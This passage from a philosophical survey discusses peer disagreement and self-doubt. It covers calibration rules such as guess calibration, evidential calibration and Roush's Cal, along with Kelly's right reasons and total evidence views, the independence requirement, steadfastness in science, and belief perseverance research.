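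Eric Wiland draws a more radical conclusion from research on self-serving bias. In *Peer Disagreement and the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2016), he argues that the equal weight view often isn't conciliatory enough. Surprisingly often, he says, someone who disagrees with an apparent peer should be at least weakly confident that the other person is right.

Suppose a woman answers 70% of a certain kind of two-option question correctly but believes she answers 75% correctly. If she judges other people accurately, those she regards as her peers will be right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent of hers, she will be right and a peer wrong on 0.7 × 0.25 = 17.5% of questions, and the reverse will happen on 0.3 × 0.75 = 22.5%. She is therefore right in only 44% of their disagreements and should lean slightly towards the other person's answer. Low scorers, who overrate themselves the most,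 should lean further.

The inference works only if she judges other people more accurately than she judges herself. If she overrates everyone, including herself, by five points, the people she regards as peers really are her peers. Random mistakes about other people can have the same effect. Suppose people are right 65% of the time on average, and she can tell only roughly who is better than that. Some of those she rates at 75% will be ordinary people she has overestimated. If everyone she rates at 75% is in fact right 70% of the time on average, she is back to even odds.

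On hard questions the argument may even support the opposite conclusion. In Moore and Small's hardest trivia quiz, participants averaged 1.4 correct answers out of ten, but thought they had got 2.6 and others had got 3.5. Someone who underrates herself relative to others in this way will take people she considers below average to be her equals. If she is right that they are below average, they are worse than she is, and she should favour her own answer.

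Wiland's conclusion is more convincing when the question is who is less biased. People regularly think they are less biased than others, and the false test scores show that they still think so during a disagreement. If someone with this habit admits that an opponent is as fair-minded as she is, the opponent is probably fairer.

### Calling an opponent biased

People often explain a disagreement by saying that the other side is biased. Both conciliatory and steadfast philosophers allow this when there is good reason for it, and Ballantyne asks what a good reason would be. The disagreement alone isn't enough, since anyone could then dismiss every opponent, including those who know far more. Sometimes the evidence is so overwhelming that only something like bias could explain why a well-informed person rejects it, as in Ballantyne's example of the Flat Earth Society. But few disagreements that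 people care about are so one-sided.

A known source of bias can justify discounting an opponent's opinion in more cases. In an example from Christensen, a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and his neighbour then learns that he is Aksel's father. She can discount his opinion without relying on her own view of the performances, so she meets the independence requirement. Ballantyne adds that she must have no evidence of anything that would offset the bias. If she knew that the father was a professional judge with special training in avoiding favouritism, the family tie would no longer be enough reason to discount his opinion. She should also remember that people sometimes overestimate how biased others are.

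The remaining strategy is closest to Lackey's argument. The philosopher Richard Fumerton says he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and that this gives him a more neutral view of philosophical and political questions. He therefore thinks he can sometimes discount the disagreement of respected intellectuals. Ballantyne reconstructs Fumerton's reasoning as an inference that somebody is biased and, since Fumerton isn't, his opponents must be.

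Ballantyne replies that research on the blind spot is higher-order evidence against the first step. Most people would say they were unbiased whether or not they were, so a person who knows about the research needs some further reason to believe that she is unbiased. More introspection won't provide one. A pilot like Aisha can't tell from how she feels whether thin air has affected her mind, but she can look at an oxygen detector. Ballantyne thinks people need an equally independent check for bias, and that without one they can discount their opponents much less often than they would like.

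His objection is strong against claims to be fair-minded, but much weaker against claims that somebody else could verify. A diner can show her friend that she has been drinking water, and a doctor can show a colleague that she has read the whole file. Facts like these are the most reliable personal information, and people rarely need to keep them private. Once the diner and her friend both know that he has had four glasses of wine and she has had none, they can see that her arithmetic is the more trustworthy.

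## Adjusting one's confidence to one's known error rate

A person's record of right and wrong answers is another fact about her that other people can check. If it shows that she is right less often than she expects, she can lower her confidence to match, just as she would subtract two degrees from a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Philosophers have tried to turn this remedy into an exact rule, but they disagree about what the rule should require of someone who misread the evidence, and about whether it still works once somebody disagrees with her.

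### People as thermometers

Roger White asks in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) whether people should treat their own beliefs as they treat other people's, as indicators of the facts that are reliable to some degree. A reliable thermometer tends to read accurately, even if bad luck has made most of its readings wrong. White thinks people have a similar tendency to reach true beliefs on a given question, and that this tendency depends on their abilities, evidence and surroundings. Someone who sees herself this way apparently can't trust her own convictions over another person's unless she already had reason to think herself more accurate, though White suspects her position isn't quite as bad as it seems.

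White also suggests, but doesn't fully endorse, a rule that Sliwa and Horowitz call guess calibration in *Respecting All The Evidence*. If someone concludes that a claim is true, her credence in it should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand. If she doesn't know how reliable she is, she should average the possible levels of reliability, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. For example, if she thinks it equally likely that she gets such questions right 50% or 90% of the time, her credence should be 70%.

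*A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield, 2015) uses the name calibrationism for views on which credence should match expected reliability, and reliability must be estimated beforehand, without using the reasoning in question. The second condition is Christensen's independence requirement. Schoenfield imagines a cocky pilot who hears that people flying at his altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time. He accepts the figure, but replies that he has now done the calculation, that there is enough fuel, and that he concluded there was, so this must be one of the times when he got it right. The independence requirement rules out this reply because it relies on the calculation whose reliability is in question.

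### Two doctors and a plate of mushrooms

Sliwa and Horowitz test guess calibration on the case of Anton, an anaesthetist who has to choose between dose A and dose B for a patient. He studies complex medical evidence and becomes highly confident, correctly, that it supports B. The hospital's chef then tells him that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's food as a prank, and that doctors in this condition choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were actually ordinary porcini, but neither man knows this. In the next room, Anton's colleague Ana has misread the same evidence and concluded that A is right. She gets the same news about the mushrooms.

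Under guess calibration, Anton should be 0.6 confident in B and Ana 0.6 confident in A, and both are then fully rational. Sliwa and Horowitz object that this ignores an important difference, since only Anton read the evidence correctly. The objection is even stronger without the mushrooms. Suppose a woman has never misjudged her evidence and has no reason to expect a mistake today. If her evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, but she slips and becomes 0.8 confident that the claim is false, her belief still counts as rational under guess calibration.

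Their alternative, evidential calibration, applies the reliability figure to whichever answer the evidence really favours. Only Anton meets this standard. Both doctors should be 0.6 confident in B, because the evidence favours B and doctors in their condition are right 60% of the time.

Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt, objects that evidential calibration gives Ana no way to correct herself. Ana can't tell from the news about the mushrooms whether she is one of the doctors who went wrong. To work out that she should have 0.6 confidence in B, she would have to read the medical evidence correctly, which she has just failed to do.

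It may also seem strange that, under evidential calibration, Anton should end up at 0.6 whether his evidence supported B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz reply that if stronger evidence gave more protection, mathematical conclusions would be especially hard to undermine, because the support for them is as strong as support can be. But someone who learns that her mind is impaired has as much reason to doubt a long piece of mathematics as anything else.

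Schoenfield thinks calibrationists face a dilemma. If people should be as confident in their own conclusion as they expect to be reliable, then being rational is too easy, because in a very wide range of cases they can be as careless with the evidence as they like and still count as rational. If they should instead have that much confidence in the conclusion their evidence supports, the rule is hard to motivate. Suppose a pilot who expects to be right 60% of the time concludes that he has enough fuel, but he has misread his instruments, which show that he doesn't. Under this rule, he should be 60% confident that he doesn't have enough fuel, though nothing he has noticed suggests this.

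The dilemma is less serious if the two versions serve different purposes. Evidential calibration is a plausible standard for judging someone's belief from outside, but it is poor advice, because only people who have already read the evidence correctly can follow it. Ana can follow guess calibration. It won't lead her to the right dose, but with 0.6 confidence she has good reason to ask for a second opinion before giving the injection.

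### Roush's rule

If a person adjusts her confidence in every claim to match her overall accuracy, she loses the difference between her stronger and weaker opinions. Suppose she makes equally many claims with 90% confidence and with 60% confidence, and 70% of the first group and 50% of the second are true. Her overall accuracy is 60%, so she would hold every claim with 60% confidence. Roush's rule instead uses her calibration curve, which gives her accuracy at each level of confidence, so she would hold the first group with 70% confidence and the second with 50%.

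Roush, in *Second Guessing*, applies it to the murder witness who learns that eyewitnesses are overconfident, and supposes that she starts out 0.95 confident that John did it. Let *q* be the claim that John is the murderer, P her own credence, and PR an objective probability, which researchers can estimate from how often similar claims turn out to be true. The derivation has four steps:

1. **The calibration curve.** PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*. When her credence in *q* is *x*, the objective probability of *q* is *y*.
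2. **Her present credence.** She notices that P(*q*) = *x*. Together with the curve, this suggests that PR(*q*) = *y*.
3. **The Principal Principle.** P(*q* | PR(*q*) = *y*) = *y*. A person's credence in a claim should match what she takes its objective probability to be. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 0.5 confident that it will land heads.
4. **The result, which Roush calls Cal.** P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*. Given that her credence is *x*, and that claims she holds at *x* have probability *y*, her credence should be *y*.

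Re-Cal is the corresponding rule for revising one's confidence. It says that someone who learns these two facts should move from *x* to *y*. If the witness had good evidence that identifications made with 0.95 confidence are right 80% of the time, she should lower her confidence to 0.8.

Step 2 contains a small gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* acknowledge. The curve gives the probability of *q* given that her credence is *x*. Strictly, this settles the probability of *q* itself only if it was also objectively likely that she would have that credence. A variant of the Principal Principle from the philosopher Peter Vranas avoids the problem. Under this variant, if a condition holds and the chance of *q* given that condition is *y*, one's credence in *q* should be *y*. Cal follows directly when the condition is that she has credence *x*.

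The witness is 0.95 confident in *q* but believes that its probability is only 0.8, which may seem contradictory. Andy Egan and Adam Elga showed that a coherent person who knows her own beliefs well can't think that she is usually wrong about a claim she is confident of. Roush avoids this result by representing the witness's confidence and her reliability with two separate probability functions, and by allowing her to be slightly unsure what her own credences are. Her state then conflicts with the Principal Principle but not with the laws of probability, so she can correct it by reasoning. Roush thinks this is essential, because people who couldn't coherently admit that they were unreliable could never learn from evidence that they were.

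Cal is the unstated step in the example of the claim held at 0.9, where *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.7. The woman should therefore start from 0.7 when her adviser disagrees.

The rule can also require more confidence. Suppose an underconfident student is 0.6 confident in an answer, but 80% of such answers have been right in the past. A classmate who is right 75% of the time disagrees. If she started from 0.6, her credence would fall to about 0.33 and she would switch to his answer. Starting from 0.8, she should end at about 0.57 and keep her own. Someone who checks her record may find that she has been deferring to others too readily.

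Roush's rule treats oneself and others alike, as White's comparison suggests. If Alice is 0.9 confident in something, but only half of the claims she holds with that confidence are true, then someone with no other evidence should respond to her opinion with a credence of 0.5. Alice should move to 0.5 as well. Like guess calibration, the rule starts from the person's own reading of the evidence, so Ana can follow it, but it also faces Schoenfield's objection that it makes rationality too easy to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that it is a general question whether rationality requires reading the evidence correctly or only reasoning well by one's own lights, and that this question doesn't depend on how self-doubt works.

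### Choosing the right record

Nobody has a track record of identifying John as a murderer, so the witness has to rely on similar cases, and how she should adjust her confidence depends on which cases count as similar. If all she knows is that confident eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, she should lower her 0.95. If she picked John at once from a properly run lineup, the experiments described earlier suggest a figure of about 0.97, and she should raise her confidence slightly.

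Roush recommends using the most specific group of cases that is relevant to the outcome and for which there are data. That favours the lineup figure here, but the rule doesn't always produce a number. The witness might also be unusually bad at recognising faces, and there may be no study of people like her who were immediately sure at a good lineup. She would then have one record that supports more confidence, another that supports less, and none that covers both facts about her.

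Choosing a record carelessly can also lead to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence for it. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that calibrationism relies on this fallacy. In the case of the two doctors, suppose 90 of every 100 such patients need dose B, and that drugged doctors choose correctly for 60% of the patients who need B and 60% of those who need A. They will choose B for 54 patients who need it and 4 who don't, so when they choose B they are right 93% of the time. They will choose A for 6 patients who need it and 36 who don't, so when they choose A they are right only 14% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 60%, but neither Anton nor Ana should have a credence of 0.6 in the dose they chose.

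This example is a serious problem for anyone who applies an overall accuracy figure to a particular answer, but less of a problem for Cal. A calibration curve comes from actual outcomes, so it already reflects how common the true answer is, though only in the population where researchers measured it. The 97% for confident witnesses, for instance, would be too high in a city where the police usually suspect the wrong person.

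A person who has lowered her confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, because about 70% of the claims she holds at 0.9 are true, has no reason to correct the 0.7 as well. The right record for a second correction covers only claims that she first held at 0.9 and then lowered to 0.7. Lowering her confidence didn't change which of those claims were true, so about 70% of them will be. If she has never made such a correction before, she has no record of this kind. She would be wrong to use her record for claims she held at 0.7 from the start. Suppose that 60% of those are true, and that 55% of the claims she holds at 0.6 are true. She would then slide from 0.7 to 0.6 and on to 0.55. Roush thinks that chronic self-doubters make a mistake of this kind.

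This answer does not work when a doubt is too general. If the mushrooms had impaired all of Anton's thinking, including the thinking he uses to apply the rule, he would have reason to distrust each correction. Sliwa and Horowitz leave this as an unsolved puzzle for any view on which self-doubt matters.

### Being unsure of one's error rate

Few people know their own calibration curves. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to people who are unsure how reliable they are. In one example, a pilot is 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel, but she is flying at an altitude where half of all people suffer from impaired reasoning. Her 0.99 therefore has a 50% chance of being the right confidence. If her reasoning is impaired, she has no idea how far off she is or in which direction, so Roush averages all the possibilities from 0 to 1 and gets 0.5. The pilot's credence should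 be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.75.

If the chance of impairment were higher, say 70%, the pilot's credence should fall further, to about 0.65. If she had started at 0.7 and had a 50% chance of impairment, it would fall only to 0.6, so the same news has a larger effect on someone who was nearly certain. These figures assume that an impaired pilot could be wrong by any amount in either direction. If she thought impairment would make her only slightly wrong, she should change her credence much less.

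Schoenfield (2016) says the calibrationist would have a very similar pilot, Aisha, be 0.5 confident instead of 0.75, but the two pilots have different information. Aisha learns that pilots at her altitude get this sort of calculation right half the time, whereas Roush's pilot learns that half of the pilots at that altitude are impaired. If impaired pilots are right half the time and the others are right 99% of the time, the group will be right about 75% of the time overall, which is the figure Roush reaches.

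Someone's uncertainty about her own record can also affect whether she should keep her answer in a disagreement. The woman who held her claim at 0.9 might have only a short record, and so think it equally likely that such claims are true 70% or 90% of the time. She should then start from 0.8, the average of the two. If an adviser who is right 80% of the time disagrees, her confidence should fall to 0.5, which leaves her no reason to prefer either answer.

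### Records made without an opponent

People usually compile their track records from questions they answered alone, and they may be much less accurate on questions where someone disagrees with them. Roush shows what goes wrong if they ignore this. Suppose one diner is 0.9 confident that her share of the bill is $45, and her friend is 0.9 confident that it is $43. Each has been right 80% of the time at that level of confidence. If the diner applies both track records, she has to conclude that each answer is 80% likely to be correct. That is impossible, because at most one answer can be correct and so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

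Roush concludes that the two records alone don't determine what the diner should believe, and that treating both friends as thermometers therefore doesn't lead to the equal weight view. But Schoenfield says that conciliatory views follow from calibrationism. They differ because Roush starts from how often each friend is right in general, while Schoenfield starts from how often each is right when they disagree. These correspond to the two senses of "peer" in the encyclopedia's entry on disagreement. If each friend is right in 50% of their disagreements, a diner who sets her credence by that rate should be at 0.5.

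The woman who held her claim at 0.9 can therefore compare it with similar past claims on which her adviser also disagreed. If her errors and his are independent, about 37% of those claims should have turned out to be true, the figure that Bayes' rule gave earlier. If she suspects that the errors are not independent, she can keep a separate list of the claims on which he disagreed and count how many turned out to be true.

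Sometimes other evidence matters more than anyone's track record. Roush considers a friend who says that each share of a dinner bill is $500. Unless the restaurant is much fancier than it looks, that figure is extremely unlikely, however confident the friend is and however good at arithmetic he usually is. The other diner should therefore keep her original credence in her own answer. Unlike Lackey's explanation of such cases, Roush's doesn't require her to know more about her own state of mind than about his. It can also satisfy the independence requirement, because she can see what sort of restaurant it is without relying on her calculation.

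### Marking one's own work

A track record is weak evidence of reliability if the person who compiled it also decided which answers were right. Sliwa and Horowitz illustrate this by continuing Anton's story. Believing that he has eaten the mushrooms, he works out doses for several other patients, and his reasoning is in fact sound. Some philosophers think that evidence of impairment need not weaken a well-supported belief, and on their view Anton may stay highly confident in every dose. But he can then review his list, judge that every dose was correct, and conclude from this perfect record that the mushrooms had no effect on him.

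Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Anton has not checked on any of the patients or found out what was in the frittata, so he has no new evidence that he is reliable. Elga's horse-racing example involved a similar mistake.

Evidential calibration stops people from raising their opinion of their own reliability just by reviewing their answers. If Anton is 60% confident that each of ten doses is right, he should expect about six of them to be right, so his list gives him no reason to revise his opinion of himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is less clear that the rule stops people who begin with no evidence about their reliability. Sliwa and Horowitz think such people may trust themselves until they have reason not to. If they had to prove their reliability first, they could never start, because collecting the proof requires trusting their memory or reasoning.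 Sliwa and Horowitz admit that this has an odd result, since someone who knows nothing about her own accuracy may be as confident as someone with ample evidence that she is perfectly reliable.

In practice, people are rarely that ignorant. Anyone who has read about the calibration experiments can use the results for people like her as a first estimate of her own error rate. To improve that estimate, she needs to check her judgments against an independent source, such as a rain gauge or a laboratory test. A doctor who counts an old diagnosis as correct because she still finds it convincing makes the same mistake as Anton.

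### How much steadfastness is left

Cal applies before anyone disagrees. The woman whose 0.9 claims are true 70% of the time should already be at 0.7 when she consults her adviser, so a steadfast norm could at most let her stay at 0.7, not 0.9. Even 0.7 would be too high if her record shows that she was right in only 37% of her past disagreements with this adviser.

She may still keep her answer when her corrected credence supports it. Suppose her record had shown that 85% of the claims she made with 0.9 confidence were true. She would be slightly more reliable than the adviser, who is right 80% of the time, and her credence after a disagreement should be about 0.59. She could reasonably keep her answer and bet on it at even odds. But if she were choosing a dose for a patient, a 41% chance of being wrong would be a good reason to check again before acting.

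## Defences of steadfastness that do not rely on felt confidence

A person who follows a calibration rule corrects her confidence once she knows how often it misleads her. Some philosophers think that a steadfast norm needs no such correction because it doesn't refer to confidence. They hold that someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her belief, however sure she feels. If they are right, studies of overconfidence show that people often break the norm, not that the norm is wrong. But it is hard to see how anyone could follow such a norm on purpose.

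### Whoever judged the evidence correctly

Kelly defended the simplest version of this idea in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which warrants a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One gives the hypothesis 0.2, while the other misreads the evidence and gives it 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. On Kelly's early view, which philosophers call the right reasons view, the first person may stay at 0.2 and the second should move down to 0.2.

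The argument has four steps:

1. What it is reasonable to believe depends on the evidence.
2. The two people have the same evidence, and each formed an opinion by assessing it.
3. Someone who already has that evidence would count it twice if she also counted an opinion that rests on it.
4. So the disagreement gives the person who judged correctly no reason to move.

This argument does not appeal to either person's feelings. Kelly applied it to his own case. He found it somewhat unsettling that many philosophers rejected his view, but he thought he would not be unsettled if he were more rational.

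Kelly later changed his mind. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he imagines a mathematician who proves a well-known conjecture alone. The proof is sound, and she is rightly almost certain of it. She then shows it to her colleagues one at a time, without letting them influence each other, and every one of them says that it fails. She clearly shouldn't remain almost certain. But if she could ignore the first colleague, she would be just as certain when she met the second, and could ignore that colleague too, and so on through the whole profession. So even one colleague's verdict must count for something.

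This example suggests that step 3 is wrong. The colleagues' verdicts are higher-order evidence about whether she read her own proof correctly, so they add to the evidence she has already counted.

### Counting the evidence and the opinions

Kelly calls his later position the total evidence view. Once the people at 0.2 and 0.8 have compared notes, what they should believe depends on both their original evidence and how each of them responded to it. Because they are peers, their two responses are about equally strong and point in opposite directions, but the original evidence still counts against the hypothesis. Both people should therefore end up between 0.2 and 0.5. The result is above 0.2 because a larger share of the total evidence now favours neither side.

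Kelly objects that, under the equal weight view, the original evidence stops mattering once people have reacted to it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two overconfident people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they meet and average their credences, both will end up at 0.8. The equal weight view would then count 0.8 as reasonable, even though the evidence still supports only 0.3.

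The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between responding sensibly to new evidence and ending up with a rational belief, which suggests a reply. In its example, Jack hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder, although he has three cats and two dogs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. He has responded sensibly to what he found upstairs, but his belief is still irrational. Similarly, the two overconfident people might respond sensibly to each other by averaging and still have an irrational belief. Kelly considers a reply of this kind and finds that it has an odd result in the original example. After averaging, both people would be at 0.5 on the same evidence, yet only the one who started at 0.2 would be reasonable.

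Cohen (2013), in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, agrees that people should believe what their total evidence supports, but argues that giving a peer's opinion equal weight does this. Cohen defends this claim fully for the person who judged the evidence correctly, but only tentatively for the person who misjudged it.

Kelly holds that the relative weight of the original evidence and peers' opinions varies from case to case. A friend's claim that each share of the bill is $450 counts for almost nothing, because the total on the bill is plain evidence against it. The opinions of many peers can outweigh the original evidence almost entirely, but only if the peers reached them independently. Kelly cites an observation that nearly all philosophers of one generation who trained at Oxford accept a distinction between truths of meaning and other truths, while most of those who trained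 at Harvard reject it. Students who adopt their teacher's belief add little weight to it, however many there are.

Kelly denies that there is a general answer to which kind of evidence counts for more. Someone applying his view therefore has to judge how strong her original evidence was, which is what her peer disputes.

### Two people who feel equally sure

Suppose two people disagree and both feel certain. Each remembers weighing the evidence carefully and thinks the other made a mistake. Kelly's early and later views both favour whoever judged the evidence correctly, but each person will believe that she did. Neither can tell from her own perspective which of them is entitled to hold firm on either view.

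Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same, but denies that they are therefore equally justified. Someone who judges correctly usually does so because she recognises that the evidence supports her belief, and recognising this justifies her in thinking that it does. Her opponent can't recognise that the evidence supports the opposite, because it doesn't. So the person who got it right is usually better justified in thinking that she did, even without separate evidence of her own reliability. Kelly adds that such evidence can't always be necessary. For example, a person can recognise that all her evidence supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon, and she then has no further evidence to confirm this.

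This is a good answer to the charge that the two people are in the same position, but it doesn't help either of them find out which position she is in. Someone who has misread the evidence will also think she has recognised what it supports. The answer would be more useful if judging correctly made people noticeably surer, but the French doctors who assessed headaches, for instance, were barely surer when they were right than when they were wrong.

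Elga's argument about a long series of disagreements leads to the same difficulty. Kelly agrees with Elga about the horse races, where the way the finish looked to each friend is a separate piece of evidence and the two together favour neither horse. But when two friends assess the same body of evidence, Kelly thinks that one of them may keep judging it correctly and reasonably conclude that the other is not her peer. He denies that this lets everyone favour herself, since she should side with her friend whenever the evidence supports her friend's view. However, a person who keeps misreading the evidence could reason the same way to the same flattering conclusion, and she would need to check the answers to discover her mistake.

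Defenders can also concede that nobody can apply the norm from their own perspective, since a standard of rationality can be correct even if it is useless as advice. Weatherson (2019) takes a similar position on both belief and ethics in *Normative Externalism*, arguing that it is important for people to live up to the correct principles, not to their own.

An overconfident person can misapply conciliatory norms too, but she can check track records to find out who her peers are. To apply the right reasons view, she would have to know who judged the evidence correctly, and she can't find that out without settling the dispute. The research on overconfidence is therefore a strong reason not to offer the right reasons view as advice, though it doesn't refute the view as a standard of rationality.

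### The pilot who calculated correctly

This separation between standards and advice is hardest to accept in the case of Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen. On the right reasons view, she may stay confident that she has enough fuel because she calculated correctly from her gauges and maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both answers leave something unexplained. If she may stay confident, it is unclear why that seems so unreasonable. If she may not, it is unclear how news unrelated to the fuel can change what she should believe about it.

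If Aisha stays confident about the fuel but accepts that her reasoning may well be impaired, she is close to epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while thinking that one's evidence does not support it. Elga's friend Daria, who believes in astrology, is in this state. Aisha's evidence does support her belief, but she has good reason to doubt that it does.

Weatherson accepts this consequence. Russell (2020), in a review of *Normative Externalism*, quotes his claim that a belief is no worse because the believer thinks it irrational. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

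1. A belief is rational if it conforms to the correct rules for forming beliefs.
2. What the believer thinks those rules require is a separate matter, even when she has good reason to think it.
3. So misleading evidence that she has made a mistake doesn't make a correct belief irrational.

Weatherson also distinguishes the rationality of a belief from the wisdom of the believer. A defender could therefore say that Aisha's belief is rational although she is unwise to keep it. But she still has to decide where to fly. Suppose she would head out over the Pacific only if the chance of running out of fuel were below 2%. If a credence of 0.99 is rational for her, it seems she should go. Anyone who thinks going would be reckless must say either that she shouldn't have that credence or that she shouldn't act on it even though it is rational.

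*Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) argues against an assumption that Weatherson finds behind many rival views, that once someone has judged what her evidence supports, the evidence adds nothing to the judgement. In the same way, a detective who already knows that a suspect was at the crime scene learns nothing more from finding the suspect's fingerprints there. If the assumption were true, Aisha's gauges would give her no further support once she had drawn her conclusion, and a reason to distrust the conclusion would leave her with no support for it. If Weatherson is right that the assumption is false, the gauges go on supporting her belief.

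Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, raises a problem for the view that evidence of a mistake can make a correct belief irrational. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, sets out her argument before replying to it. On this view, rationality must have two tiers, one for responding to evidence about the world and another for responding to signs that one has done this badly. The tiers can conflict. The first requires Aisha to be confident because of her gauge readings, and the second forbids it because of her altitude, so she goes wrong whatever she does. A further rule could settle which requirement wins, but she might then learn that pilots at her altitude misapply that rule too.

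Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that evidence of one's own error has only limited power to cancel good reasoning. Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that some theories of how such evidence works escape her main argument, though she raises other problems that also threaten them.

Kelly's later view avoids the most extreme form of akrasia because it counts evidence that Aisha's mind may be impaired as part of her total evidence. She should therefore become less confident, just as someone should trust a calculation less if she did it when tired. But Kelly has no method for deciding how much less confident Aisha should be, such as whether her confidence should be 0.98 or 0.6. It would be reckless to fly on at 0.98 and sensible to turn back at 0.6.

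### May the disputed reasoning count?

Christensen's independence requirement seems to rule out all of these defences. If a person must set aside her own reasoning about the disputed question, she usually has nothing left to show that she is right and her peer is wrong, so she should move towards her peer's view. Lord (2013) rejects this argument in *From Independence to Conciliationism*.

Lord imagines a woman who moves into an apartment where Adams used to live. Adams's mail keeps arriving, and Priscilla, who sorts it at the post office, believes that Adams still lives there. The new tenant knows that only she and her roommate live there. Surely she may dismiss Priscilla's belief for that reason, even though her own belief rests on the same reason. A defender of independence could reply that she may instead point to having more evidence than Priscilla. Lord finds it bizarre that she would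 be allowed to mention having more evidence but not to say what it is.

Narrower versions of the requirement might avoid the problem. One covers only people who share the same evidence, but Lord thinks it fails too, because a professor may tell a student that he has misread a passage simply by pointing to what the passage says. Another covers only peers, and it has no counterexample that both sides would accept. But experts are not a novice's peers, so this version doesn't explain why a novice shouldn't dismiss a whole field of experts just because they disagree with him, which is what Christensen wanted independence to explain.

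Lord rejects the version for peers as well. Suppose the tenant's roommate, Mark, has all her evidence and is normally just as sensible, but believes that Adams lives with them. Lord thinks she can dismiss Mark's belief without finding out whether he is drunk, and that learning he was sober wouldn't change anything. On Lackey's view, learning this would remove much of the tenant's advantage. Lord claims to have refuted only this way of arguing for conciliation, not conciliation itself.

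Lord complains that independence never lets people cite their actual evidence. Justin (2025) answers this in *More Hope for Conciliationism* by arguing that a person needs to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. For example, Rory has just read a magazine article about the Black Death when her colleague Max, normally her equal on well-known history, says that it never happened. She cannot rely on what everyone learns at school, because she and Max are peers on that, but she can rely on the article.

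However, Justin acknowledges that his rule may give the wrong answer if Max has read the article too. Rory could then no longer use the article against him, yet she would seem just as entitled to dismiss what he said. The rule works better for Aisha. Thin air casts doubt on her whole calculation, so she can't use the result to dismiss the warning.

Justin thinks that conciliation probably follows if evidence of one's own unreliability should affect one's beliefs about the world at all. He thinks it is still an open question whether such evidence should affect them, so independence alone can't settle the dispute with Weatherson and Lasonen-Aarnio.

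### Scientists who refuse to converge

A steadfast scientist may help her field even if she has misjudged the evidence. Cocchiaro and Trpin review the case for this in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*. If scientists give way whenever their peers disagree, they may all settle on a false theory before anyone has properly explored the alternatives. Kevin Zollman's computer models suggest that scientists who resist strong evidence against a favourite theory can prolong a disagreement enough to prevent a mistaken consensus. Michael Strevens argues that scientists who want credit more than truth spread themselves across more research programmes, which improves the community's chances of finding the truth.

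Supporters also cite Joseph Priestley, who stood by the theory that things release a substance called phlogiston when they burn, and the naturalists who resisted Darwin's theory until they died. These examples are weaker evidence than the models, because nobody knows how chemistry or biology would have developed if they had conceded.

Overconfidence is no objection to this defence, and may even be useful if it keeps people working on unpopular ideas. But the defence supports pursuing an idea, not having a high credence in it. Suppose exactly one of two explanations of a rare disease is correct, and everyone gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. Each of two teams has an independent 50% chance of proving the explanation it works on, if that explanation is correct. If both teams work on A, the chance that anyone finds the answer is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. If one team works on each, the chance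 is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%.

The field does better if the teams divide between the rival explanations, and this does not require anyone to be overconfident. The team working on B, the less likely explanation, can give it a credence of 0.4 and keep working on it. Some excess confidence might still help, since people may work harder on ideas they believe in. But the hope of credit could also draw a scientist to the less likely explanation, because she would have fewer rivals there.

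Cocchiaro and Trpin think that scientists remain under pressure to conciliate even when steadfastness benefits their field. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London disagreed about what proportion of infected people would die. They had roughly the same data, mostly from China and Italy. Perhaps both interpreted it reasonably, but they couldn't both be accurate, so each still had reason to become less sure. Ferguson said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. Cocchiaro and Trpin doubt that anyone could have known this so early, and add that the epidemiologists he knew of may not have formed their opinions independently.

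One suggestion is that steadfastness is more appropriate when researchers can go on gathering evidence, and conciliation when they can't. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover, for example, should conciliate because they can't gather more evidence. A single dispute can call for both. Ferguson and Giesecke could each have spent years developing their own approach, but a government deciding whether to close schools needed an estimate of the death rate immediately. For that purpose, each should have given a figure that took the other's opinion into account.

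## Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ferguson and Giesecke disagreed about what their data showed, but both thought the data were worth using. Psychologists have also studied people who keep a belief after learning that the evidence behind it was worthless, which they call belief perseverance. Unlike a steadfast person, who still has her evidence but disagrees with a peer about what it supports, someone whose belief perseveres has lost her evidence. None of the steadfast norms described so far permits her to keep the belief, but she may think she is following one, because people often don't notice that they have lost their evidence.

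### Suicide notes and firefighters

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments in which 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some participants that they had done well and others that they had done badly, and later explained that they had assigned these results at random beforehand. The participants understood this, but the false results still influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future.

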